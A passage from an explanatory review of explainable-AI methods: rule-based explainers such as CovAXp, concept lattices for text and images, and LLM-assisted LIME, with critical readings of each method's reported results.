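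CoBoT's best result on abalone, a table of shellfish measurements, is an accuracy of 98% with 13 boxes. The boxes belong to 12 feature sets, and boxes from different sets may overlap. To find the right set for a new observation, CoBoT has to query the model and run the explainer for the predicted class, so the choice of set can already reveal the class. A reader who has only the observation's measurements could not use the boxes as successfully, so the 98% isn't comparable with CFIRE's F1 scores.

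### The cost of a table that reflects the model

A table made from explanations can show things that a raw table can't, such as how the mortgage model treats home owners with debt. But every row requires an explanation. Explaining all 1,974 observations in the home-equity task, with 5,000 perturbed copies of each, takes almost ten million queries. Explaining only a random subset, as ExplainReduce does, would take fewer.

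The rules also inherit the explainer's faults. When Müller, Toborek and colleagues used LIME on the breast-w data, 56% of the explanations contained no feature with a positive weight. CoBoT keeps only features that count in favour of the prediction, so the rows for these observations were empty. Integrated gradients did not have this problem. A raw data table doesn't have it either, because it records attributes that the applicants actually have.

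### CovAXp and rules without counterexamples

Comparing observations with one another, without making perturbed copies, can also produce rules that reflect the model. *Precise and Efficient Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva, KR 2026) presents an algorithm that does this, called CovAXp. CovAXp queries the model once for each observation in a sample S and reuses those outputs for every explanation.

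An explanation of the prediction κ(v) for an observation v is a set of features E such that

for every x in S: if x_i = v_i for all i in E, then κ(x) = κ(v).

In other words, every sampled observation that agrees with v on those features gets the same prediction. The explanation is irreducible if removing any one of its features would break this property.

To find one, CovAXp lists the sampled observations from other classes and marks the features on which each differs from v. A rule excludes an observation if it uses at least one of the marked features, so a valid rule needs a marked feature in every row of the list. Finding the shortest such rule is NP-hard. CovAXp instead adds features one at a time, starting with those that have the highest score:

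score(i) = (number of observations from other classes that differ from v on feature i) + (share of observations from the same class that agree with v on feature i).

It skips any feature that excludes nobody new or that makes an earlier choice redundant, and it backtracks when it reaches a dead end. For loan application 1, which the model accepts, the scores are:

| | a: steady job | b: owns home | c: past default | d: high debt |
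|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected applications that differ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Share of accepted applications that agree | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| **Score** | **2** | **2.75** | **3** | **2.75** |

CovAXp chooses c, on which application 1 differs from both rejected applications, and this gives the rule "no past default → accept". For application 5, the same procedure gives "past default → reject". These two rules are also the anchors that covered the whole table.

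The second part of the score decided the choice here because b, c and d were tied on the first. But the second part cannot exceed 1, while the first can reach thousands in a large sample. So the score depends mostly on how well a feature excludes other classes, and coverage of the same class matters only when features are almost tied. In the paper's worked example, which has nine observations and five yes-or-no features, CovAXp finds a rule with four conditions that applies only to the observation it explains. The shortest valid rule has three conditions and also applies to a second observation of the same class.

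Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues prove that, with the default settings, the rules are irreducible and have no counterexample in the sample. A user can set a maximum rule length, or get shorter rules by allowing a few counterexamples. The researchers do not prove a limit on how often the search may backtrack, so the evidence for its speed comes from experiments.

They tested CovAXp on random forests trained on 35 tables, with ten observations from each and samples of up to 10,000 rows. One competitor, which Rudin and Shaposhnik proposed in *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2023), finds the shortest valid rule. Another, FastAXp, from *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* (2025), quickly finds an irreducible rule without searching for a short one. GreedyCF builds rules greedily and may include unnecessary conditions. The averages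 below leave out 28 observations on which anchors or GreedyCF ran out of time or memory.

| Method | Conditions per rule | Seconds per rule | Own class covered | Other classes excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 4.16 | 62.0 | 26% | 96% |
| GreedyCF | 4.54 | 19.6 | 8% | 100% |
| Shortest rule | 2.36 | 1.36 | 10% | 100% |
| FastAXp | 3.44 | 0.15 | 5% | 100% |
| CovAXp | 2.48 | 0.11 | 13% | 100% |

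CovAXp found a shortest valid rule for all but 36 of the 350 observations, and no rule took much more than a second to find. The 100% in the last column is true by definition, because the researchers checked the rules on the same sample they built them from. A rule with no counterexample among 10,000 observations may well have one among the next 10,000, especially if it matches only a few observations.

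The coverage column matters most for someone who wants to read few explanations. A CovAXp rule applies to 13% of its class on average. If every rule covered exactly that share, covering a class would take eight rules without overlap and more with it. Anchors cover twice as much because they tolerate some exceptions. Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues compare single rules and do not count how many are needed to cover a whole data set, so they have not shown that CovAXp reduces that number.

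Rudin and Shaposhnik also have a version that searches directly for the valid rule that matches the most observations. *Explaining with Greater Support* (2023) gives an example from credit data in which 594 people meet two conditions and the model predicts that all of them will default.

An analyst could then choose a small set from many such rules. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) does this for image models, looking for the K explanations that together cover the most images. Out of thousands of candidates, ten or fewer were enough for full coverage. The analyst could try the same with CovAXp, since 10,000 rules at 0.11 seconds each would take about 18 minutes.

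## Text and images

Sangroya and colleagues tested Guided-LIME only on tables. Text and images have no ready-made columns, so anyone who wants to choose among them with a concept lattice must first decide what the attributes are. Nobody had used a concept lattice this way for language tasks when Madsen, Reddy and Chandar published their survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* in 2021. A brief search in early December 2026 found no later application, though one may exist.

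Madsen, Reddy and Chandar also note that few methods combine local explanations into a picture of the whole model. Most of those methods work only on tables, because with other data it is harder to compare two explanations and tell whether they show different aspects of the model. SP-LIME can handle text because it treats each document as a bag of words, a record of which words it contains, ignoring their order. This turns a collection of documents into a table.

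### A table of documents and words

A text version of Guided-LIME could start from the same bag of words. Each document is a row, each word is a column, and a cross means that the document contains the word. This needs no threshold, unlike debts or ages, but someone still has to decide which words get a column and whether "waiter" and "waiters" share one. The rest of the procedure stays the same. LIME also works with the presence or absence of words, so the shortlist and the explanations would use the same features.

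Suppose the collection consists of four restaurant reviews:

1. "Cheap, not bad."
2. "Bad, not cheap."
3. "Friendly waiter, tasty food."
4. "Rude waiter, awful food."

| Review | cheap | not | bad | waiter | food | friendly | tasty | rude | awful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × | × | × | | | | | | |
| 2 | × | × | × | | | | | | |
| 3 | | | | × | × | × | × | | |
| 4 | | | | × | × | | | × | × |

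Reviews 3 and 4 share exactly the words "waiter" and "food", and no other review has both, so ({3, 4}, {waiter, food}) is a formal concept. The implication waiter → food also holds, with reviews 3 and 4 as its examples.

Reviews 1 and 2 have identical rows in the table, although one is praise and the other a complaint. A redundancy test would drop one of them. That does no harm if the black-box model also ignores word order, because it then gives both reviews the same output. But a modern language model uses word order and would probably classify the two differently, so their explanations would differ too. Columns for pairs of neighbouring words, such as "not bad", would separate the reviews, but a vocabulary of 1,000 words has a million possible pairs.

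Synonyms cause the opposite problem. Reviews 2 and 4 are both complaints, but they share no crosses because "bad" and "awful" are different columns. In the lattice, review 2 is no closer to review 4 than to review 3.

Rare words produce useless rules. "Friendly", "tasty", "rude" and "awful" each occur in only one review, so each implies every other word in that review. The rule friendly → tasty, waiter, food has a confidence of 1, like waiter → food, but only one review supports it. A real collection can have thousands of words that occur in a single document, and if the method ranks rules by confidence, such rules could fill the list. A minimum support threshold removes them, but it also removes any rare word that strongly affects the model's output. The lattice may stay manageable, since nearly all the cells in the table of documents and words are empty.

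The rules also tend to describe the subject of the documents. People who write about the waiter usually write about the food too, but that doesn't explain why a model calls a review positive or negative. A model of opinions is more likely to rely on "friendly" and "awful". Suppose the method keeps one example of waiter → food and one of cheap → not, bad. Two of the four possible shortlists contain only praise or only complaints, so a reader of either learns nothing about how the model handles the other kind of review.

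### Topics and learned concepts as attributes

Columns could stand for something broader than words. In the restaurant example, an analyst might use "price", "service", "praise" and "complaint". Review 1 then has price and praise, review 2 has price and complaint, review 3 has service and praise, and review 4 has service and complaint. This solves the problems with negation and synonyms, provided that the person or model filling in the table interprets the sentences correctly. If the black-box model classifies opinions, its output can supply the praise and complaint columns, which takes one query per review.

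However, the only implications that hold in this table and have an example are trivial ones, such as price → price. Half the reviews about price are praise and half are complaints, as are those about service. Guided-LIME chooses examples of rules, so it would have little to choose from. An analyst would have to choose reviews directly from the concepts, for instance one for each combination of subject and opinion.

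For larger collections, a topic model can supply the attributes. *Conceptual Topic Aggregation* (2025) combines concept lattices with Top2Vec, which places texts, words and topics in one vector space, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together even if they use different words. It computes only the iceberg lattice, to limit the lattice's size. Lattices can also be used to find the topics. *Large Language Model and Formal Concept Analysis* (2026) compares a lattice with a language model on this task. Using topics as attributes reduces the number of columns but makes the other weakness worse, because a topic is by definition what a text is about.

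Attributes learned by a model could be closer to the reasons for its output. *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning* (2026) deals with models that first identify the concepts an input shows, such as "has wings", and then derive their output from those concepts. The concepts are described in text and serve as the attributes of a lattice. In such a model, inputs whose rows have the same crosses get the same output, as long as the crosses capture everything the first stage passes to the second. Most black-box models have no concept stage, so an analyst would have to extract concepts from their internal workings, which requires more access than LIME does.

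### Decisive attribute sets

The closest work on text uses a lattice to produce explanations. Radja, Djouadi and Tabia (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Explainability for Multi-Label Classification via Formal Concept Analysis*, explain classifiers that can give a document several labels at once, such as "python" and "mysql" for a programming question. To explain one document, their method

1. finds its k nearest neighbours in the data,
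2. queries the classifier for the labels of those neighbours,
3. builds a table with a column for every pair of a label and a word, and puts a cross where a document contains the word and the classifier gives it the label,
4. computes the formal concepts and removes redundant ones, and
5. derives "decisive attribute sets" from the rest.

A decisive attribute set is a smallest set of words that is enough for the classifier to predict a label, whatever other words the document contains. This is the same idea as an anchor without exceptions.

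The experiments used three types of classifier and three collections: questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, restaurant reviews from Yelp, and reports of aviation incidents (TMC2007-500). The averages for each collection come from ten randomly chosen documents. The table gives the range of running times across the three classifiers.

| Collection | Documents | Words | Labels | Label–word pairs | Seconds with 100 neighbours |
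|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 499 | 100 | 5 | 500 | 0.21–0.23 |
| Yelp | 10,806 | 671 | 5 | 3,355 | 1.7–30 |
| TMC2007-500 | 28,596 | 500 | 22 | 11,000 | 42–1,200 |

The method needs at most 100 queries here, compared with 5,000 for LIME, but building the lattice can take much longer than running the queries. On the aviation reports, the slowest case took 20 minutes.

The method also produces a lot to read. For one Stack Overflow question with 50 neighbours, a classifier based on random forests labelled 36 of the neighbours "mysql", and the method found 17 decisive sets for that label. The most common was the single word "sqlalchemy", the name of a database tool, which accounted for nine neighbours. Nine of the 17 sets accounted for one neighbour each, including "change", "login" and the pair "position" and "can". For Yelp reviews with 100 neighbours, the same type of classifier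 had an average of 184 sets across the five labels, which is more rules for a single review than most people would accept for a whole model.

Six of these 17 sets do not fit the definition, because they contain a shorter set from the same list. For instance, the list includes both "database" and the combination of "database", "python" and "mysql". If "database" is enough by itself, the longer set isn't a smallest one.

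The claim that the sets are enough for a prediction has a more serious problem. In a worked example with six observations, Radja and colleagues name the attribute a₃ as decisive for the class c₂. Three of the observations have a₃, but the classifier gives c₂ to only one of them. The method misses the two counterexamples because its table has a cross only where the classifier assigns the label. An observation that has the attribute but gets a different label leaves an empty cell, just like an observation without the attribute. The percentage reported for each rule also leaves out counterexamples. For "sqlalchemy" it is 18%, because nine of the 50 neighbours fall under the rule, but it does not show how many neighbours contain the word and get no "mysql" label.

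The paper states that its method achieves high local fidelity, but its results give the number of sets, the share of words that appear in them and the running times, none of which measures fidelity. An analyst could easily measure it by checking each rule against all the neighbours, whose labels are already known.

### A classifier built from lattices

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Document Classification via Concept Lattices* (2022), Parakal and Kuznetsov tested how well concepts made of words can separate documents by subject. They used 1,000 newsgroup documents from ten classes, such as food, politics and space. They extracted 96 keywords and built one lattice for each class from 90 training documents, keeping the other ten documents in the class for testing. The lattices had between 185 and 986 concepts.

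A simple classifier compared each test document's keywords with the intents in every lattice and classified 64% of the documents correctly. A second version used a neural network, trained to recognize which concepts are directly connected in a lattice, to predict which concepts a new document would connect to. This version gave less weight to connections with concepts that also matched many documents from other classes, and it classified 74% correctly. With only 100 test documents, each figure has a sampling error of more than four percentage points.

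For each class, Parakal and Kuznetsov list the concept that contributed most. It is {cup, inch, vegetable} for food, {bbc, government, local} for politics and {medical, wvnvms} for medicine. "Wvnvms" looks like the name of a computer, so the classifier seems to have picked up a quirk of the archive, as the classifier of Christian and atheist posts did with "Posting" and "Host". A reader can spot this because the intents are short lists of words. The six-layer neural network that links documents to the concepts is harder to read, and the lists of words do not explain why it links a particular document to a particular concept.

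Neither method chooses observations to explain. Radja and colleagues start from a document someone has already picked, and Parakal and Kuznetsov replace the black-box model instead of explaining it. They show that lattices of text are practical with roughly 100 keywords, but not that a lattice would find more informative documents than a random draw.

### What an explanation of a text costs

A good shortlist matters more when each explanation takes a lot of computation, as in the newest versions of LIME for text, which use a large language model for every explanation. Ordinary LIME deletes words at random, which turns "The movie was bad" into "movie bad". The black-box model has learned from normal sentences, so its output for such fragments may be a poor guide to how it processes the original. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Polat and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to fill the gaps instead.

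The method first decides which words to keep and which to replace. The language model must leave the kept words unchanged and fill the gaps with fluent text. Each pattern of kept and replaced words produces one new text. Half of the texts are meant to preserve the original prediction and half to change it. The black-box model classifies all of them, and the rest works much as in LIME. Mihaila and colleagues use only 20 texts per explanation, compared with the thousands of perturbed copies in ordinary LIME.

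They tested it on 150 short texts: 50 sentences from film reviews, 50 hateful or offensive posts and 50 ungrammatical sentences. The black-box models were versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, and had classified all 150 correctly. People had marked the words that justified each label. The score is the chance that an explanation ranks a marked word above an unmarked one, so a random ranking would score 0.5.

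| Method | Film reviews | Toxic posts | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe (free paraphrases) | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM has the highest score on all three tasks, though 0.598 is not far above chance. Its 135% advantage over LIME on grammar looks so large partly because LIME did much worse than a random ranking. Broken sentences can't be the only reason for LIME's low score, since SHAP also deletes words and scored 0.544. The scores measure agreement with people, not fidelity to the model. If a model relies on a word that no person would consider relevant, a faithful explanation should rank that word highly, but this test would count that as an error.

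Each explanation took one call to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from 2025, and used an average of 844 input tokens and 1,806 output tokens. A token is a word or part of a word. All 150 explanations took just under 58 minutes, or about 23 seconds each. LLiMe, which uses a language model to generate free paraphrases, needed 3,550 calls and 11 hours for the same texts. It also failed to explain 86% of the toxic posts, probably because the language model refused to paraphrase them.

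At LIME-LLM's rate, SP-LIME's first step, explaining every document, would take 26.5 million tokens for a collection of 10,000 and, with one call at a time, 64 hours. A shortlist of 100 documents would take 265,000 tokens and 38 minutes. Parallel calls would shorten the wait but not reduce the number of tokens. But 10,000 explanations would need only 200,000 queries to the black-box model, compared with 50 million for ordinary LIME. If the black-box model is slow or expensive to query, LIME-LLM may therefore take less time or money than ordinary LIME.

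As with tables, a random shortlist of the same length would reduce the number of explanations just as much. Prototypes are another option. *Text Explainability* (Robeer, 2021) documents a library that runs LIME and SHAP on text and includes MMD-critic, a prototype method for explaining a whole data set. A good measure of similarity between texts treats "bad" and "awful" as close.

### Why superpixels do not match across pictures

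For images, LIME's features are patches called superpixels. An algorithm divides each picture separately, so the number, shape and position of the patches depend on the picture. One photograph of a wolf might have 40 patches and another 55, and patch 7 might show an ear in the first and snow in the second. This doesn't matter within one picture, because LIME only has to identify which of its patches affect the prediction.

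SP-LIME adds up the weights in each column, and a lattice groups rows that have crosses in the same columns, so both need a column to mean the same thing in every row. In a table of documents, the column "food" does. In a table of pictures, the column for patch 7 could combine an ear from one picture with snow from another, and its total would be meaningless. Cutting every picture into the same grid of squares makes the columns match in position, but two pictures of a wolf, one with the wolf on the left and one with it on the right, would still have no crosses in common.

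The columns need to describe content, and one way to get such columns is to turn pictures into text. *Conceptual Topic Aggregation* uses an image-to-text model to describe each picture. The methods for documents then apply, with all their weaknesses. A description may also leave out something the black-box model relies on, such as the snow in a picture of a wolf, in which case no column will record it.

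### Covering a vision model's behaviour with ten explanations

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (May 2026) uses named concepts such as "harbour" and "forest" as features that mean the same thing in every picture. The researchers passed captions about each concept through CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in one vector space, to get a direction for that concept. They then fitted a linear map between CLIP's space and the internal representation of the vision model they wanted to explain. This let them erase a concept from the representation of a picture and check whether the model's prediction changed.

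They looked for two kinds of explanation. An abductive explanation is a smallest set of concepts that keeps the prediction the same when all the others are erased. For one group of ship pictures, "harbour" was enough by itself. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction.

The researchers then explained whole behaviours. A behaviour is a group of pictures that the model treats the same way, such as all the deer it classifies correctly or all the lakes it mistakes for pasture. They used five models, with vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts, and two data sets, RIVAL10 (animals and vehicles) and EuroSAT (satellite images). For each model they picked one correct and one mistaken behaviour at random, and used at most 700 pictures per behaviour. Most of the mistaken behaviours had fewer than 100.

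Each behaviour had hundreds or thousands of different explanations. A greedy algorithm chose a few of them to cover as many pictures as possible. The researchers compared up to three ways of erasing concepts. In the four behaviours they report in most detail, the best way covered every picture with at most five explanations, and the second best with at most ten. Explanations with one or two concepts usually applied to more pictures than longer ones. When the researchers split a behaviour's pictures in half, the most frequent explanations were usually largely the same in both halves.

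"Every picture" here means only those for which the model's prediction stayed the same when the erasure procedure ran without erasing anything. For one type of model, one erasure method often left no pictures that passed this test, so the researchers dropped that method for those models. The figure of five also comes from picking the best erasure method for each behaviour after seeing the results, and no single method was best for every behaviour.

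The coverage applies to one behaviour at a time. Each data set has ten classes, so the correct predictions alone form ten behaviours, and at five explanations each, a reader would need 50. The total could be lower if classes shared explanations, but when the researchers mixed several behaviours, each explanation covered a much smaller share of the pictures.

The method also assumes that restoring an erased concept never turns the model away from its original prediction. This assumption lets a single check confirm that two concepts out of 300 are enough, instead of requiring a check of every combination of the other 298. The researchers present evidence that the assumption is reasonable for their models, but it isn't guaranteed to hold for others. One of the erasure methods removes only what the vocabulary can express, so anything else in the representation stays and may help keep the prediction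 the same.

Some of the explanations are hard to believe. Among the five that covered the most pictures of annual crops were "fairy" and "coal", and one for ships combined "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". These could be real faults in the vision model, like the wolf and husky classifier's reliance on snow. They could also come from an inaccurate map between the model and CLIP, which the researchers suggest may explain some of the differences between models. A reader can't tell which without further tests, such as adding the named object to the pictures or removing it.

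Like ExplainReduce, the method chooses among finished explanations, and the researchers allowed up to ten hours for each run of the search that produced them. But the same concepts could help to choose pictures before any are explained. Each picture has a strength for every concept, so marking the strong concepts with crosses would give a formal context with pictures as rows. Unlike Guided-LIME's table, this one would change with the model, because the strengths come from the vision model's own representation. The cut-off would have to be high, because if every positive strength counted as a cross, about half the cells might be full, and a table with 700 pictures and 300 concepts could then have billions of formal concepts.
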